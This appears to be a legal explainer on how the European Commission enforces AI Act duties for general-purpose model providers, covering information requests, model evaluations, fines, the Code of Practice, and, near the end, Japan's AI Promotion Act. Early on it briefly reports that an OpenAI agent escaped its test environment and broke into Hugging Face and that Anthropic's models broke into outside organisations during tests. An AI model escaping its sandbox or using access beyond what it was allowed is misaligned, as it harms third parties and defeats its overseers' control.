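Since the duties began to apply in August 2025, the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Office describes these dialogues as a "first tool of choice" and expects to intensify them, according to the European Commission's help-site entry *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. A dialogue needs no specific trigger. Providers have no duty to take part and the Commission cannot fine them for declining, but the AI Office can then use its formal powers.

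The AI Office first handled two security incidents of July 2026 in this way. An OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models broke into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. Officials said in a news report carried by Euronext that both companies told the Commission before going public. One official added that the Commission would see whether it needed to "follow up more formally", and it later did.

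The Act also allows the AI Office to start a "structured dialogue" with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. A provider cannot insist on such a dialogue first, because the AI Office decides whether to hold one.

The Commission can also learn of a possible breach from outside. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower tool for people who work with providers, and a channel for companies that build their own systems on someone else's model. Those companies have a right to complain under Article 89(2). The AI Office's general complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties in Articles 53 to 55, so a novelist who thinks a provider's training-content summary is inadequate can write to the Commission but has no formal complaint procedure.

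### Requests for information

Under Article 91, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation the provider has to keep under Articles 53 and 55, or for anything else the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission does not have to suspect a breach. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also prompt the Commission to request information that the panel needs for its own tasks.

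According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, each request for information must state its legal basis and purpose, what is required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider or its EU representative "shall supply" the information. Lawyers may answer for the provider, but the provider remains responsible for what they send.

The Act sets no minimum time for a reply. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which lays down the procedure for evaluations and fines, allows an extension if the provider asks before the deadline and gives good reasons.

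Failing to comply with a request is a separate ground for a fine, so the Commission could fine a model provider for ignoring one even if the provider met every requirement of Article 53. A provider could probably refuse to answer questions that would force it to admit an infringement, because the EU courts allow companies to do so in competition cases. It would still have to hand over existing documents and answer factual questions.

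### The first requests

The Commission first used this power in August 2026. The best-supported date is 24 August, given by Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler is a partner at Prighter, a firm that represents model providers in the EU. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests two days later. A law firm's article on the legal news site Mondaq gives 29 August, but the press had already reported the requests by then.

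The article on Mondaq describes two sets of requests from the Commission. One covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations, and how providers monitor their models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, but they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. They had to provide the summary and explain how they comply with EU copyright law.

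Other accounts separate the two sets less clearly. Borak reported that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received questions about safety, security and training. The news site Arab48 reported in October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies on safety and security, and that Chinese companies were among those that had received requests. It also noted that a request is not a finding of wrongdoing.

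According to Mätzler, the letters were titled "Simple request for information". This caused some confusion about whether companies had to answer, because in EU law the recipient of a simple request may often ignore it. The Digital Omnibus, which added Article 75a to the AI Act, uses the term in this sense. When the AI Office sends a simple request under that article, it must explain that the company does not have to reply, although any reply must be correct and not misleading. To compel a reply, the AI Office must adopt a formal decision.

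However, Article 75a applies to AI systems, such as a chatbot from the company that developed the underlying model. Requests about the models fall under Article 91, which does not distinguish between simple requests and decisions. A provider must answer an Article 91 request, whatever the request is called.

A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, so one that ignored such a letter might argue that the title misled it. This argument would be weak, because the letter must state its legal basis and Article 91 clearly requires an answer. A company like OpenAI could receive both kinds of request, one about a model and another about ChatGPT, so it needs to check which article each letter cites.

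The Commission later sent more questions about the July incidents, covering security, external evaluation and monitoring. Henna Virkkunen, its Executive Vice-President responsible for technology, disclosed them at a summit in Dublin in October. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered to be insufficient.

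According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked the two companies in November how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bot Mutiny reports that legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents. A provider could argue that a model still in testing falls under the Act's exclusion for research before release. The Commission could answer that the systemic-risk duties already apply during development. The dispute matters less if the model was already on the market, or if the incident revealed weak security that also affects released models.

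### Evaluations of the model

Before August 2026, the Commission could get access to providers' models only if the providers agreed. The privacy association IAPP reported that OpenAI had granted it access to a new model earlier in the year, while Anthropic came under pressure to do the same for Claude Mythos, a model that had raised concerns about cyberattacks. A Commission spokesperson said that once the new powers began, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

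The AI Office can now evaluate a model in two situations, after consulting the AI Board. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets them out:

- **To assess compliance.** The AI Office may do this only if the information it gathered under Article 91 is insufficient, so it normally has to send a request first.
- **To investigate systemic risks at EU level.** This applies only to models with systemic risk. It does not require an earlier information request. A formal warning from the Scientific Panel, known as a qualified alert, is the main example of a trigger.

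The provider must then give the access the Commission requests. An ordinary API may not be enough, because it gives only the model's answers, usually with safeguards switched on. The implementing regulation therefore allows the Commission to request access to source code, model weights, the infrastructure that runs the model, and the means to inspect and change the system's state during a test. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging, so that the provider cannot see how the Commission is testing the model.

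The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. It must consider, among other things, any contracts the experts had with the provider in the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing but cannot veto the appointment. If the provider refuses access, the Commission can fine it for the refusal alone.

### Corrective measures

Under Article 93, the Commission may request three kinds of measures where they are "necessary and appropriate". It can ask a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, for example by publishing a missing training-content summary or appointing an EU representative. It can ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These measures are formally requests, but a provider that does not comply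 risks a fine.

In the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the provision on requesting compliance lists Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55. The Commission therefore cannot use that provision to request a serious incident report that a provider has failed to submit. It could instead ask for the information under Article 91 or fine the provider for breaching Article 55.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can offer mitigation measures during a structured dialogue. The Commission may make them binding by decision and close the matter. This could spare the provider a finding of infringement and give the Commission a quicker result. But if the provider breaks its commitments, the Commission can reopen the proceedings.

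Restricting a model could cost its provider more than a fine, because the provider would lose European revenue for as long as the restriction lasted. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expects corrective orders to outnumber major fines in the first year. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies is a bigger risk than a fine.

### How large a fine can be

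The text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets a single maximum fine of 3% of the provider's total worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum applies to providers with turnover below €500 million.

| Worldwide turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €3 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
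| €2 billion | €60 million | €60 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The fixed amount can therefore be a large share of a small provider's turnover, such as 15% for a company with €100 million a year. The Act's rules on AI systems cap fines for small and medium-sized companies at the lower of the two figures, but Article 101 does not. The Commission must still keep the fine proportionate and take account of the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, as well as any commitments the provider made under a code of practice.

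The "preceding financial year" is probably the year before the Commission's decision, as in EU competition law. If a fast-growing provider's turnover rose from €10 billion to €20 billion during an investigation, its maximum fine would rise from €300 million to €600 million. Article 101 also does not specify whether a parent company's turnover counts. Including it could greatly increase the maximum fine for an AI developer that belongs to a larger group.

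The Commission can impose a fine on four grounds:

- The provider infringed the Act's rules.
- It failed to comply with an information request, or gave incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.
- It failed to carry out a measure requested under Article 93.
- It refused access for an evaluation.

In each case the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

The same ceiling applies to all four. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* wrongly gives a lower maximum, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, for ignoring information requests or denying access. Those figures come from Article 99(5), which covers false or misleading information about AI systems. The article is right that the 3% ceiling is lower than the maximums under the EU's Digital Services Act (6%) and the GDPR (4%).

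It is less clear whether the Commission can impose periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company fails to comply. Article 101 mentions them in its rules on setting the amount, and the implementing regulation mentions them in its rules on time limits, but neither clearly lets the Commission impose them on model providers. The Omnibus created such a power for AI systems in Article 75c. The Commission has a clearer legal basis for a one-off fine against a provider that refuses to answer.

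### From opening a case to a decision

The implementing regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, 2026). Its rules on proceedings apply when the Commission is considering a fine. The Commission can request information, evaluate a model or ask for corrective measures without opening proceedings. The August letters were therefore a formal use of its powers, but they did not mean that it had opened a case against the recipients.

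In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures even before it opens proceedings, and stop a provider from making a model available. It needs a prima facie finding of infringement (one that looks sound on first examination) and a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects.

A provider might challenge this power in court. The AI Act allowed the Commission to write detailed arrangements and safeguards for fining proceedings, but an order that keeps a model off the market goes well beyond procedure. The Commission could reply that Article 93 already lets it request such a restriction. Even if the power is valid, Article 101 does not list breaching an interim order as a ground for a fine.

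Once proceedings are open, the Commission must send the provider preliminary findings setting out what it thinks the provider did wrong before it can impose a fine. The provider has at least 21 days to reply in writing, in no more than 50 pages, excluding annexes that contain only evidence. Twenty-one days is short for a dispute about, say, whether a risk assessment followed the state of the art, so providers will probably ask for extensions.

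The provider can see the Commission's file only after it has received the preliminary findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets blacked out. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts hired by the provider can normally see the other documents unredacted, but must not share them with the provider. This lets them check evidence from a competitor, for example, without revealing that competitor's secrets. Neither the provider nor its advisers can see the Commission's internal documents.

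If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must close the proceedings by decision. It can reopen them later, for instance if it relied on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, for a continuing infringement, from the day it ends. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts the five years, up to a total of ten. If a provider gave a misleading answer in September 2026, the Commission could normally fine it until September 2031. If the Commission sent another request about the matter in March 2030, the deadline would move to March 2035. Further requests could extend it to September 2036 at the latest. Time spent in litigation before the EU courts does not count.

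Article 94, read with the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, also gives providers the more general procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Article 18 requires an authority to state the exact grounds for a measure and normally to hear the company first. These rights matter most for corrective measures, because the implementing regulation's detailed safeguards concern fines.

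### Review by the EU courts

A provider can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has "unlimited jurisdiction" over the amount and may cancel, reduce or increase it. A challenge therefore carries some risk, although increases are rare in competition cases. The provider would normally bring its case in the General Court, the lower of the institution's two courts, and could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law.

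For other binding decisions, such as one requesting access to a model, the courts can only decide whether the Commission acted lawfully. They can annul the decision but not replace it with their own. A challenge does not automatically suspend a decision, so a provider that wants to withhold access in the meantime has to ask the court for interim relief.

No EU court has yet ruled on what Articles 53 and 55 require. The first major fine would probably lead to a ruling on terms such as "adequate" cybersecurity, and the Commission would have to defend its interpretation without precedent under the Act.

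### How hard should the Commission push?

Just before the Commission's powers began, a group of researchers and civil-society organisations sent a letter urging it to use them "with confidence and resolve", arguing that the regime's credibility depends on penalties in appropriate cases. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, said the first three to six months would probably shape enforcement for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Touzet wants the AI Office to focus on the few providers with the most capable models, without waiting for a major incident.

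In November another group, which included the Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to ensure that the Commission follows up its requests with all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The group also wants the EU to verify what providers say about their computing use and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what the providers themselves declare.

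A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office intends to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. The Commission argues that dialogue helps providers improve their practices, and that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are carrying it out. Other reasons for cautious enforcement are that many of the duties call for judgement, that providers know far more about their models than the regulator does, and that a company expecting a fine may volunteer less information.

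Limited resources also constrain enforcement. The AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, with 34 in its regulation and compliance team and 38 in its AI safety team. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, subject to the 2027 EU budget. The Commission also faces political pressure. After it announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies.

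The August requests suggest that dialogue alone is not enough. A year after the duties began to apply, more than 30 companies had neither published a training-content summary nor joined the talks. Some may have had only older models, which the duties do not cover until August 2027. For the rest, a violation would be comparatively easy to prove, since anyone can check whether a company has published a summary.

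A fine over missing paperwork would do little to reduce the risks that most concern SaferAI. A case about inadequate security or risk assessment at a leading developer would matter more, but would take longer and be easier to lose. The Commission would probably need to evaluate the model first, or at least obtain much better evidence than the companies have volunteered. The replies to its information requests are therefore important, and it has good reason to penalise a provider that refuses to answer or misleads it, even while it is still working out what the safety duties require.

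## What does a provider risk by refusing to sign the EU Code, or by signing and not following it?

The Commission can fine a provider only for breaching the AI Act or failing to cooperate with its requests, so neither refusing to sign the Code nor breaking a commitment in it is an offence. A provider that does not sign has to show in its own way that it complies with the Act, and can expect more questions. A provider that signs but does not follow the Code loses the easiest way of showing compliance, and the broken commitment may be used as evidence against it.

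### Four positions

Whether to sign and whether to comply are separate choices, which produce four positions.

| Position | Has the provider broken the law? | How can it show compliance? | Do commitments under the Code count if there is a fine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs and follows the Code | Normally not, unless the Act requires more than the Code | By showing that it does what the Code sets out | Yes, and probably in its favour |
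| Signs and departs from the Code | Only if the departure also breaches the Act | By other adequate means, for the part it does not follow | Yes, but broken commitments are unlikely to help |
| Does not sign, but complies in another way | No | By explaining its own measures and why they are enough | There is nothing to fine |
| Neither signs nor complies | Yes | It cannot | It has made none |

Signing the whole Code does not prevent the Commission from investigating a provider. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the July incidents, although both have signed the Code in full. The investigation does not show that either company failed to follow it.

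Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), a provider that does not adhere to the Code "shall demonstrate" alternative adequate means of compliance. A provider that met every other duty but refused to explain how would arguably breach this requirement, and Article 101 allows fines for infringing any "relevant provisions" of the Act. The Act sets no deadline for the explanation, so the Commission would probably ask for it before considering a fine.

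A provider in the fourth position breaks the law by failing to comply with the AI Act, not by refusing to sign the Code. For example, a non-signatory without a copyright policy infringes Article 53 just as a signatory without one does.

### When a signatory breaks a commitment

None of the four grounds for a fine in Article 101 mentions codes of practice. According to the European Commission, a signatory may withdraw from the Code at any time, although the signing procedure sounds contractual because the form needs the signature of someone with authority "to bind the provider" to the Code. Withdrawal ends the benefits of signing but would not undo an earlier breach of the Act.

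The AI Office monitors whether signatories follow the Code. If it finds that one has broken a commitment, it still has to connect that failure to a duty in the Act, which is easier for some commitments than for others.

Suppose a signatory takes five days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, which the Code requires it to report within two. It has broken its commitment, but it has infringed Article 55 only if five days is an "undue delay". The Commission could cite the Code's deadline as evidence that reporting within two days is feasible, and the provider could reply that it first had to find out whether its model caused the disruption.

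The link is weaker for Commitment 8 of the safety and security chapter, which concerns a company's internal organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines how providers should interpret it. A signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that the whole arrangement works (assurance). It must also give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture".

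Article 55 mentions none of this, so if a signatory never made anyone responsible for assurance, the Commission would have to show that the signatory's assessment or mitigation of systemic risk was inadequate as a result. It may even be unclear whether a signatory has broken the commitment. The report finds that the measure on allocating responsibilities most needs clarification, and offers a detailed checklist for it.

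A signatory could face worse consequences for misleading the Commission about a departure from the Code than for the departure itself. If the Commission formally asks whether a signatory has carried out a measure, a false answer can itself lead to a fine. This rule does not clearly cover misleading documents that a signatory submits under the Code on its own initiative, because they do not answer a request. The Commission could close that gap by formally asking the same question.

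Signatories had more room for delay at first, but the Commission's promise not to reproach them for incomplete implementation expired in August 2026. In another set of answers, the Commission says more cautiously that it "will not necessarily" consider late implementation a broken commitment. That statement has no end date, but it refers to the Code's July 2025 publication as recent, so it would be a weak excuse for delay now.

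### What the Commission promises signatories and expects of others

The Commission focuses its enforcement of signatories on whether they follow the Code. In its July 2025 guidelines, it also promises them "increased trust" because they will be open about the measures they take.

The Commission expects providers that do not sign the Code to explain their own measures, for instance in a gap analysis. It warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to evaluate their models throughout each model's life.

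The European Commission's reason for the extra requests is that the AI Office will know less about how non-signatories comply, so it will typically need more detail from them, including about changes to their models. A non-signatory can therefore reduce the number of requests by volunteering good documentation.

A gap analysis might, for example, cover external testing. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the practices of eight AI developers, including Meta and xAI, with the relevant parts of the Code. Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, unless a model is comparably safe to one already assessed or they cannot find evaluators after reasonable efforts. They must give the evaluators adequate access, which can include access to the model's internal workings and to versions with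 the fewest safeguards. A non-signatory that relied on its own staff would have to explain why their tests are as likely as external ones to find dangerous capabilities. It could point out that Article 55 requires evaluation and adversarial testing but does not mention outside evaluators.

In its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the European Commission expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively, whether or not it signs the Code. Under the guidelines, signatories submit their safety frameworks and model reports through EU SEND, a secure document platform, and non-signatories use the same platform to report how they intend to comply. Signatories have the advantage that the Code sets out what to report, while other providers have to work this out and defend their choice.

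The Commission has the same legal powers over providers that sign the Code and those that do not, and refusing to sign is not in itself a ground for evaluating a model. The Commission's guidelines suggest a gap analysis only as an example of how a provider that has not signed could show compliance. When assessing compliance, the AI Office may also consider whether a provider has implemented relevant technical standards.

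### How commitments count when the Commission sets a fine

Under Article 101(1), the Commission must take commitments made in codes of practice into account when it sets the amount of a fine. Under the guidelines, however, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor, depending on the circumstances, if the provider has implemented them.

The Act prevails where the two differ, so the Commission must consider a signatory's commitments in every case, but it does not have to reduce the fine. The Act sets no discount and does not specify whether commitments count for or against the provider. A company that carried out nearly all the Code's security measures and negligently omitted one would have a good argument for a lower fine, but a company that signed and then ignored those measures would not, even though it also "made" commitments.

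Breaking a commitment to the Code might even worsen a provider's legal position, because a signatory accused of negligence can hardly claim that it did not know what the Code recommended. This effect is probably limited, since the Code is public and any large provider could be expected to know it.

A non-signatory has no commitments under the Code to count. It can still argue that its own safeguards made the infringement less serious.

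### Meta refused the whole Code

Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the Code, which UGGC Avocats' *AI Act* calls a "categorical refusal". Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote on LinkedIn that the Code created legal uncertainties for model developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He argued that it would hold back the development of advanced AI in Europe and harm European companies wanting to build on such models. He pointed to a letter in which more than 40 European companies had asked the Commission to pause the rules.

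The European Commission disagrees on both legal points. It says that signatories get more legal certainty and that the Code helps providers meet existing duties "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". It published its guidelines, which include the warning of more requests for non-signatories, on the same day as Meta's announcement.

Meta's objection about scope has some basis. The Code asks for things the Act does not mention, such as independent evaluators and a healthy risk culture. But the Commission cannot fine anyone merely for omitting them, so the Code does not extend the law. The objection would be much stronger if the Commission treated every measure in the Code as the minimum for everyone. Meta's argument about uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that rejects the Code must still interpret the Act's own terms, which are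 vaguer.

Because Meta refused to sign the Code, it must show compliance with Articles 53 and 55 by alternative means if it places its newest model, Muse Wonder, on the EU market. Meta released the model in October 2026 and says it matches ChatGPT and Claude on coding and professional work. A model at that level would almost certainly be one with systemic risk, and the AI Act's relief for open-source providers does not extend to such models. Both articles would therefore apply whether or not Meta publishes the weights, although Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, describes that decision, which Meta had not announced, as decisive for its obligations under the Act.

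There is no public sign that the Commission has acted against Meta under these articles since August 2026 or accepted Meta's alternative means of compliance. Meta may have been among the unnamed recipients of the first information requests.

Meta has since signed a different code, the Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content. Markus Reinisch, its vice-president of public policy for Europe, announced the decision in July 2026 and linked it to Meta's existing work on labelling (Reinisch, 2026, *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*). That code covers duties under Article 50, such as marking AI-generated images, so signing it does not help Meta show compliance with Articles 53 and 55.

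### xAI signed one chapter of three

xAI announced at the end of July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter. In a post on X, it said that it supported AI safety, but that other parts of the Act and the Code were "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It called the copyright provisions an over-reach.

xAI can therefore rely on the Code for the duties in Article 55, but not for those in Article 53. It needs another way to show that its technical documentation is complete, that companies building on its models get enough information, and that its copyright policy is adequate. It could use the Code's Model Documentation Form without signing the transparency chapter, which would make the first two easy to explain.

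Copyright leaves more room for disagreement. Signatories promise a contact point for complaints, which the Act does not mention, so xAI could leave it out and still comply. It could not ignore rightsholders' opt-outs. If it were fined over copyright, its safety commitments would probably count for little, because they concern different duties.

As with Meta, the Commission has not said publicly how it has treated xAI under these duties since August 2026. According to Mätzler, the AI Office's requests show that it expects providers to have signed the Code by now or complied with "its three chapters another way". The AI Office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about Article 55. A company in xAI's position should therefore have an explanation ready for the two chapters it rejected.

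A better-known EU case about xAI's chatbot, Grok, arose under a different law, the Digital Services Act. In January 2026 the Commission opened a formal investigation into the social network X after manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material appeared there, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). At the time, the Commission did not yet have its enforcement powers over model providers, and the case did not result from xAI's partial signature of the Code.

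### Do signatories do what they promised?

No published study appears to check signatories' conduct against each of the Code's commitments. Several studies do something similar, but they mostly measure what companies publish. Much of the Code concerns documents for the AI Office or for business customers, which outsiders cannot see.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored AI developers on how much they disclose about their models. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories, mostly because they disclosed more about what happens after a model's release. The researchers doubted that the EU's policy had caused much of the difference. The Code came out midway through their work, and the Commission could not yet impose fines. Companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

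A later comparison found a much smaller difference. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, covered 39 models from 13 providers. Four of those providers had signed the Code and accounted for 18 of the models. The signatories' average transparency score was 27.6, against 26.3 for the others. The results varied by subject:

| Subject of disclosure | Signatories | Non-signatories |
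|---|---|---|
| Use and deployment | 63.0% | 46.8% |
| Distribution and access | 76.8% | 84.9% |
| Architecture and properties | 93.5% | 100% |
| Training and data | 45.1% | 51.2% |
| Computing and energy | 5.6% | 16.7% |

The researchers suggest that non-signatories did better on most subjects because more of their models have openly available weights, and releasing weights requires a provider to document the architecture. The low figures for computing and energy do not prove that signatories broke their commitments, because the transparency chapter requires them to record this information for the authorities but not to publish it.

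The Code's safety chapter relies on each signatory's own framework for managing severe risks, so if that framework is vague, the AI Office will struggle to show that the signatory departed from it. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve such frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, covering how companies identify, analyse and treat risks and who is responsible for them. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not determine whether a company had kept them. The criteria came from risk management in other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, so a low score does not show that a company fell short of the Code.

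The clearest evidence concerns the public summary of training content, which the Act requires but the Code does not cover. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (2026) sets out a framework for grading these summaries, and Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) report the results for five of them in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*. Four passed, including those from Hugging Face and the Swiss AI initiative, while the summary for Microsoft's Phi model failed. As of March 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had published none. Microsoft, OpenAI and Google had signed the full Code, so a signature was a poor guide to whether a company had met this duty. Some of the missing summaries may be for older models, whose deadline is August 2027.

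### Is the Code compulsory in all but name?

Some lawyers think the Code is voluntary mainly on paper. William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the final text "far closer to a baseline for proving compliance". The firm also warned of a two-tier system in which signatories would be shielded for a year even if they did not comply, while others faced immediate legal risk. Jones Day's *EU AI Act European Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) expects providers that adopt neither the Code nor a comparable framework to face more complex compliance work and closer scrutiny. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) says the Code's structure suggests that it could inspire binding rules.

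Signatories and non-signatories do face different supervision, but the two-tier argument was overstated even in 2025. The Commission could not take enforcement action against any provider before August 2026, so its leniency toward signatories gave them no extra protection from fines. The Commission also invited all providers that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office, whether or not they had signed.

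Providers can take other routes, which is the main reply to these critics. The think tank interface accepts this, but calls the Code "more or less a manual for compliance" that shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. A provider that rejects the Code will therefore still want to read it closely, because the officials who judge its alternative will have the Code in mind. Mätzler's phrase about complying with the three chapters "another way" shows how easily alternatives can come to be judged against the Code.

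The pressure to sign also varies between companies. Meta has the money to design its own safety procedures and defend them. A small provider may spend less by adopting the ready-made ones in the Code, although if its model poses no systemic risk, it only has to justify its documentation and copyright policy.

The Code would become compulsory in practice if the Commission rejected alternative means of compliance simply because they differed from the Code. There is no public sign that the Commission has done so. A provider could challenge such a rejection, because Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require the Commission to assess whether the provider's own means are adequate. The first reasoned decision on a non-signatory's methods will therefore be better evidence of whether the Code is compulsory in practice than the number of requests the non-signatory receives.

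## What do Japan's AI Promotion Act and its guidelines ask of a developer?

Japan's AI Promotion Act requires companies that develop or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but it has no penalty for those that don't. The Japanese Guideline is more specific. It makes five voluntary requests of developers, on governance, transparency, safety, business continuity and the holders of rights in data. Neither text has anything comparable to the detailed duties in Articles 53 and 55 of the EU AI Act.

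Two other voluntary texts add detail: the AI Guidelines for Business and a code on generative AI and intellectual property that the government adopted in August 2026.

### Article 13 gives a task to the government

Article 13 instructs only the government, which has to write guidelines, and no other article of the Act requires companies to follow them.

The government intended the guidelines to be non-binding. In January 2025, Japan's Cabinet Office explained the bill article by article to the Cabinet Legislation Bureau, which checks government bills before they go to the cabinet, and described the guidelines as having no coercive force. The guidelines had to reflect international norms, mainly those of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started in 2023 under Japan's presidency. The Cabinet Office reasoned that these norms do not necessarily oblige countries to impose binding rules on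 their people, so non-binding guidelines were an acceptable response.

The Cabinet Office based the bill on a 2014 act promoting medical research and industry, and comparing the two supports this reading. Under Article 12 of the medical act, the state is to take measures so that researchers and companies observe the law and official research guidelines, whereas Article 13 of the AI Promotion Act does not mention observing the guidelines.

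### "Must cooperate" in Article 7

Most of the Act's 28 articles concern the state. One Asia Lawyers considers Article 7 effectively the only one addressed to companies. It covers "utilization business operators", meaning anyone who intends to develop or provide products or services that use AI, or to otherwise use AI in their business. This includes both a developer that sells access to its language model and a bank that uses the model to answer customers.

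Article 6 covers universities, public research corporations and other institutes that research and develop AI. A company that both trains and sells models arguably falls under Articles 6 and 7, in which case the stricter wording of Article 7 would apply.

The two articles differ in their verbs. In the English version by Japanese Law Translation, research institutes are to "endeavor to cooperate" with government measures, as are ordinary citizens under Article 8. Businesses "must cooperate". Japanese drafters use these forms for different purposes:

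- ***Shinakereba naranai* ("must")** is the usual form for a legal duty. Article 7 uses it for cooperation by businesses.
- ***Tsutomeru* ("endeavor")** asks for effort, not a result. Someone who tries and fails has done what the law asks.
- ***Mono to suru* ("is to")** usually states a general principle and leaves more leeway than "must". Articles 6 and 8 combine it with "endeavor", which makes them very soft.

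The stricter wording for businesses looks deliberate, because the 2014 medical act only required them to endeavor to cooperate. The Cabinet Office justified the change by saying that businesses are important in bringing AI from research into everyday use. It headed its explanation "duty to cooperate", although the article is titled "Responsibilities of Utilization Business Operators".

Nevertheless, it is doubtful that Article 7 creates an enforceable duty. It requires companies to cooperate with the measures that the government implements under Article 4, but Article 4 only makes the government responsible for having measures. Neither article specifies what a company has to do, by when or for whom. The Act also uses the word "responsibilities" for what it expects of citizens, who would not be breaking the law by taking too little interest in AI. Japan's basic laws, which set out the principles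 of a policy field, contain similar provisions, and lawyers usually read them as statements of principle.

Article 7 is best understood as formally a legal duty, but one too vague to enforce by itself, because an authority or court could rarely tell whether a developer had met it. The duty would be clearer if the government made a specific request, such as asking a developer how a harmful incident happened. Refusing would then be hard to reconcile with "must cooperate", though the Act would still have no penalty for it.

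The government seems to have had requests like this in mind. In February 2025 an expert panel recommended a statutory basis for asking companies in Japan and abroad for information and other cooperation. In its interim report, which Japan's Cabinet Office published, the panel argued that the government could not investigate AI incidents or track how companies use AI without their help.

Article 7 probably does not make the Japanese Guideline binding, even though it requires businesses to cooperate with government measures and issuing guidelines is such a measure. The government adopted the Guideline to encourage voluntary efforts, and a duty to cooperate with that policy can hardly make the efforts compulsory. Reading Article 7 as making the Guideline binding would also contradict the Cabinet Office's account of Article 13.

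The first half of Article 7 asks businesses to endeavor to become more efficient and create new industries by actively using AI. The Act is mainly a law to promote AI, so a company that avoided AI altogether would be further from its aims than one that used it with a mediocre risk policy.

### The five requests in the Japanese Guideline

The Guideline lists ten elements for everyone to consider, including safety, fairness, privacy, fair competition and innovation. Each organisation is to respond at a level that suits its size, its position, the risks of its AI and the technology available at the time. The Artificial Intelligence Strategic Headquarters decided against "a single definition or standard of appropriateness" because, it said, the risks of AI and society's tolerance for them will change as the technology develops.

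Developers and other businesses should pay special attention to five matters.

| Request | What the developer should do | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | Set up processes to identify, assess and address risks throughout the AI's life, with management involved | What level of risk is "acceptable" |
| Transparency | Explain the origin of training data and outputs, and tell users about the AI's limits and prohibited uses | What counts as "reasonable limits" to explanation |
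| Safety | Assess misuse such as cyberattacks and fraud, and reduce false or biased outputs and malfunctions | Which measures are "appropriate" |
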